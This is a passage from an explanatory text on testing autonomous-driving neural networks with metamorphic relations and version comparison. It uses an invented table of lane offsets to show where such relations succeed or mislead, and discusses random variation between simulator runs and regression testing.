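A separate algorithm then summarises the results as if-then rules to help developers see which conditions make the versions behave differently. In CARLA simulator tests of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, the search found more distinct severe differences than simpler search methods did.

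Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that relations can reveal problems that fixed safety limits miss. The invented offsets below illustrate this, but also show how a relation can give misleading results. The lane-departure limit is 1 m, and the relation allows the offset to increase by up to 0.3 m in fog.

| System | Largest offset, clear | Largest offset, fog | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | Holds |
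| Version A after an update | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | Violated by 0.3 m |
| Version B | 0.8 m | 0.9 m | Holds |
| Version B after an update | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | Violated by 0.2 m |
| Always steers straight | Leaves the lane | Leaves the lane at the same place | Holds |

The update to version A has used up most of the safety margin in fog. The relation detects this, but a one-metre limit would not. The update to version B improves driving in both fog and clear weather, but violates the relation because clear-weather driving improved more. The network that always steers straight satisfies the relation because it fails in the same way in both conditions. Comparing versions doesn't detect this fault either if both versions share it.

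The simulator already records the lane offset, so a developer can combine the relation with an ordinary limit on that offset. The combined check would catch the last network and show that the update to version B is harmless.

Random variation is harder to deal with. In the lane-keeping runs of Sorokin and colleagues, the largest offset varied by up to 0.7 m between repeats of the same drive, more than twice the tolerance in this example. If repeated drives have a standard deviation of σ and vary independently, the difference between two drives has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, and comparing that difference across two versions raises it to 2σ. A search makes this worse because it keeps the largest differences, including those that arose by chance. Repeating the drives would help, but each combination already takes four drives, so running each one five times would take 20.

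Practitioners at the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied thought CoCoMagic could support regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The method suits regression testing better than judging a new network, because the developer already has other evidence of how well the older version drives.
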